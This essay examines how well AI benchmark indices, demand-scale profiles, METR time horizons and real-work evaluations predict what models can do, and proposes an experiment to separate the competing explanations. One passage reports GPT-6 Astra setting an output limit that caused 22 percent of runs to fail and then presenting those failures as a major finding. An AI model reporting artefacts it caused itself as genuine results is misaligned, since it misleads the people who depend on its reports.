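How well a model's score on one benchmark predicts its score on another also depends on the range of models compared. Suppose each score is the model's overall strength plus a quirk specific to that benchmark, and the quirks have a standard deviation of 5 points. In a sample that mixes old and new models, overall strength might have a standard deviation of 15 points, so it would account for 225/(225 + 25), or 90 percent, of the variation in scores. Among the leading models of a single month, strength might have a standard deviation of 3 points. With quirks of the same size,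 it would then account for 9/(9 + 25), or 26 percent.

A common factor that easily separates a 2023 model from a 2026 one may be little help in choosing between two released in the same week. The same would happen with people if a psychologist tested only those of similar ability. A fairer study of AI would compare models of similar size, training and release date, and measure how much of the common factor remained.

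Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a single score for AI capabilities, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, explains that the method behind the index puts models and benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty. The Policy Lab added human results because the raw scores are hard to interpret. It also wants the next version to have separate axes for fluid intelligence and the messiness of real work, to make clear that models don't exceed experts in every respect.

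A single index score leaves out differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a small difference in score, such as three points, may reflect a large difference in ability or almost none.

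### Eighteen scales instead of one number

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use 18 scales that they fixed in advance by writing rubrics for the demands that a question can make. *Scales++* (2025), a follow-up that uses the scales to choose small sets of test questions, lists most of them, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, verbal comprehension, understanding other minds, recognising what one doesn't know, and five kinds of knowledge. In the follow-up, the language model GPT-4o rated every question from 0 to 5 on each scale.

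A model's results on the rated questions give it a profile of abilities on the same scales. Zhou and colleagues use the ratings, along with a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, to build an "assessor" that predicts whether the model will succeed on a question it hasn't attempted.

Suppose a question about a contract is rated 4 for verbal comprehension and 3 for logical reasoning. A model that usually handles comprehension up to level 5 but reasoning only up to level 2 will probably fail it. The same model may do well on another question about the same contract that needs only careful reading. We couldn't predict this difference from the model's average score on legal questions.

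Zhou and colleagues report high predictive power on unseen questions, including questions from tasks and benchmarks not used to build the assessor. This is the right test, because a measure that works only on familiar benchmarks would be of little use for new tasks. The profiles also don't depend on which other models were tested, unlike a person's standing on g.

Good predictions from 18 scales don't show that there is one underlying ability, because a model with 18 unrelated abilities could also be predictable. To test for a single ability, researchers could predict performance on the same unseen tasks twice, once from the full profile and once from a single number, and compare the errors. If the single number predicted performance nearly as well, it would be reasonable to speak of one general ability.

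The profiles also describe what a model can do now, not how fast it improves. One of the scales covers forming concepts, learning and abstraction, but a model answering a single question has no chance to practise. And rating a question in advance is easier than rating a job whose hardest part is working out what to do.

### Two models that tie on the index

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent.

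Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are about level on Epoch's index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra, which again averaged 65 percent. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

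The index evidently doesn't measure something that mattered for this work. But the October round covered only five kinds of task, and if the November round was similar in size, a large gap on one or two kinds could account for most of the difference. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered, so the remaining tasks are partly selected for being hard. It had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt.

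Fable 5.2 also leads GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. In this one comparison, the ranking on a test of learning matched the choice of Epoch's staff, and the ranking on the general index did not. With only two models, a random ranking would match the staff's choice half the time.

Another set of professional tasks favours the other model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, even though it was weak at software engineering. If the ranking of two leading models depends on which test of professional work is used, an index may have no single ranking to predict.

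Comparisons between more distant models are more consistent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects on which a model's work was at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system scored 2.5 percent when the test came out. Later scores were 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Better software around the models contributed to the rise, but progress on benchmarks has come with some progress on paid work.

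### Time horizons and tasks that need judgement

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate that time for each task and then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. A curve of this kind can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

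- p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t.
- H is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.
- β is the steepness of the curve.

If the horizon H is 27 hours and the slope β is 1, the model has at least an 80 percent chance of success only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours. If β is 2, this limit rises to 13.5 hours. When the curve is steeper, the model's success depends more closely on task length, so its horizon is a better guide to whether it will complete a given task.

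Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

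The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the completion times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent.

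METR also set tasks that need judgement, and models are improving on these too but remain weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Yet the article also describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from clearly below it a year earlier. These two results are consistent only if a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR's staff.

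Some forecasters have used index scores to estimate time horizons for newer models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who uses index scores to judge how long a real task a model can complete. It casts less doubt on METR's direct measurements, because part of the error may come from extrapolating from index scores.

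Few tests outside short games measure learning itself. One exception is EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models learned from earlier attempts, but Li and colleagues found clear gains over repeated attempts at their text games. If the same models learned in one test and not in the other, that would be direct evidence against a single ability to learn, but the two groups may have tested different models.

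### Why test scores might not carry over

The format of benchmarks may explain much of the gap. Benchmark questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, while someone at work has to find the relevant files, notice what is missing and decide when the job is done. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares forecasting automation from benchmark scores to searching under a streetlight. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmarks.

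In one experiment from the October study, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much the models it was testing could write that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. A benchmark would normally have included a workable limit, so this weakness in GPT-6 Astra would not have appeared.

Another explanation is feedback. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, works best when a program can check every answer, as it can in mathematics and coding but not in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but notes that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. If feedback is the explanation, today's models are weak at judgement because nobody could train them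 well on it, and they might improve quickly with enough expert grading. However, a system that can't learn until somebody builds a grader is still less adaptable than one that can learn from the sparse comments people get at work.

Models' abilities may also be uneven. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concludes that such research is still difficult for leading agents, though it calls the findings tentative. The difficulty could reflect a real weakness in some ability, such as telling an important result from an accidental one. Nobody has identified a simple pattern behind the unevenness. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several possible causes on METR's records and found little or no support for any of them, which its author attributes mainly to limits in the data and method.

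Strict pass marks also make some gaps look larger than they are. Suppose a client accepts a piece of work only if it meets all of 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently 90 percent of the time. The client will accept 12 percent of the model's work. That rises to 36 percent if the model meets each requirement 95 percent of the time, and to 67 percent if it meets each one 98 percent of the time. A strict pass mark could explain a low acceptance rate for freelance projects, but not GPT-6.2 Astra's 65 percent on Epoch's tasks, because that score gives credit for each item.

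### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Researchers could write four versions of the same piece of work. For a small experiment on language models, the versions might be:

| | A program can check the result | Experts have to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete brief | Run the experiment with the settings given and report the accuracy | Read a full set of results and pick out the main finding |
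| Incomplete brief | Find settings that let nearly every run produce an answer | Choose the question and the settings, then report what matters |

People would also need to do all four versions, because some may just be harder. If format is the main problem, models should fall further behind people when the brief is incomplete, even if a program can check the result. If the problem is a lack of feedback in training, models should fall behind on the expert-judged versions, even with a complete brief. If models are uneven in their underlying abilities, the gaps should differ from one model to another and follow the demands of each version, which researchers could rate on Zhou and colleagues' scales.

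For the expert-judged versions, researchers could use questions from good papers that aren't yet public and ask the papers' authors to grade the answers. The models could not have seen the results, and the graders would know the subject well.

Each model would then make several attempts at new questions of the same kind, with expert comments after each attempt. Improvement over those attempts would measure learning on open-ended work. Researchers could choose models of similar size and age and compare this improvement with the same models' improvement on games with hidden rules. If the same models improved fastest on both, the case for adaptability as a single quantity would be much stronger. If a general index predicted improvement on the open-ended work just as well as the games did, there would be little reason to measure adaptability separately.
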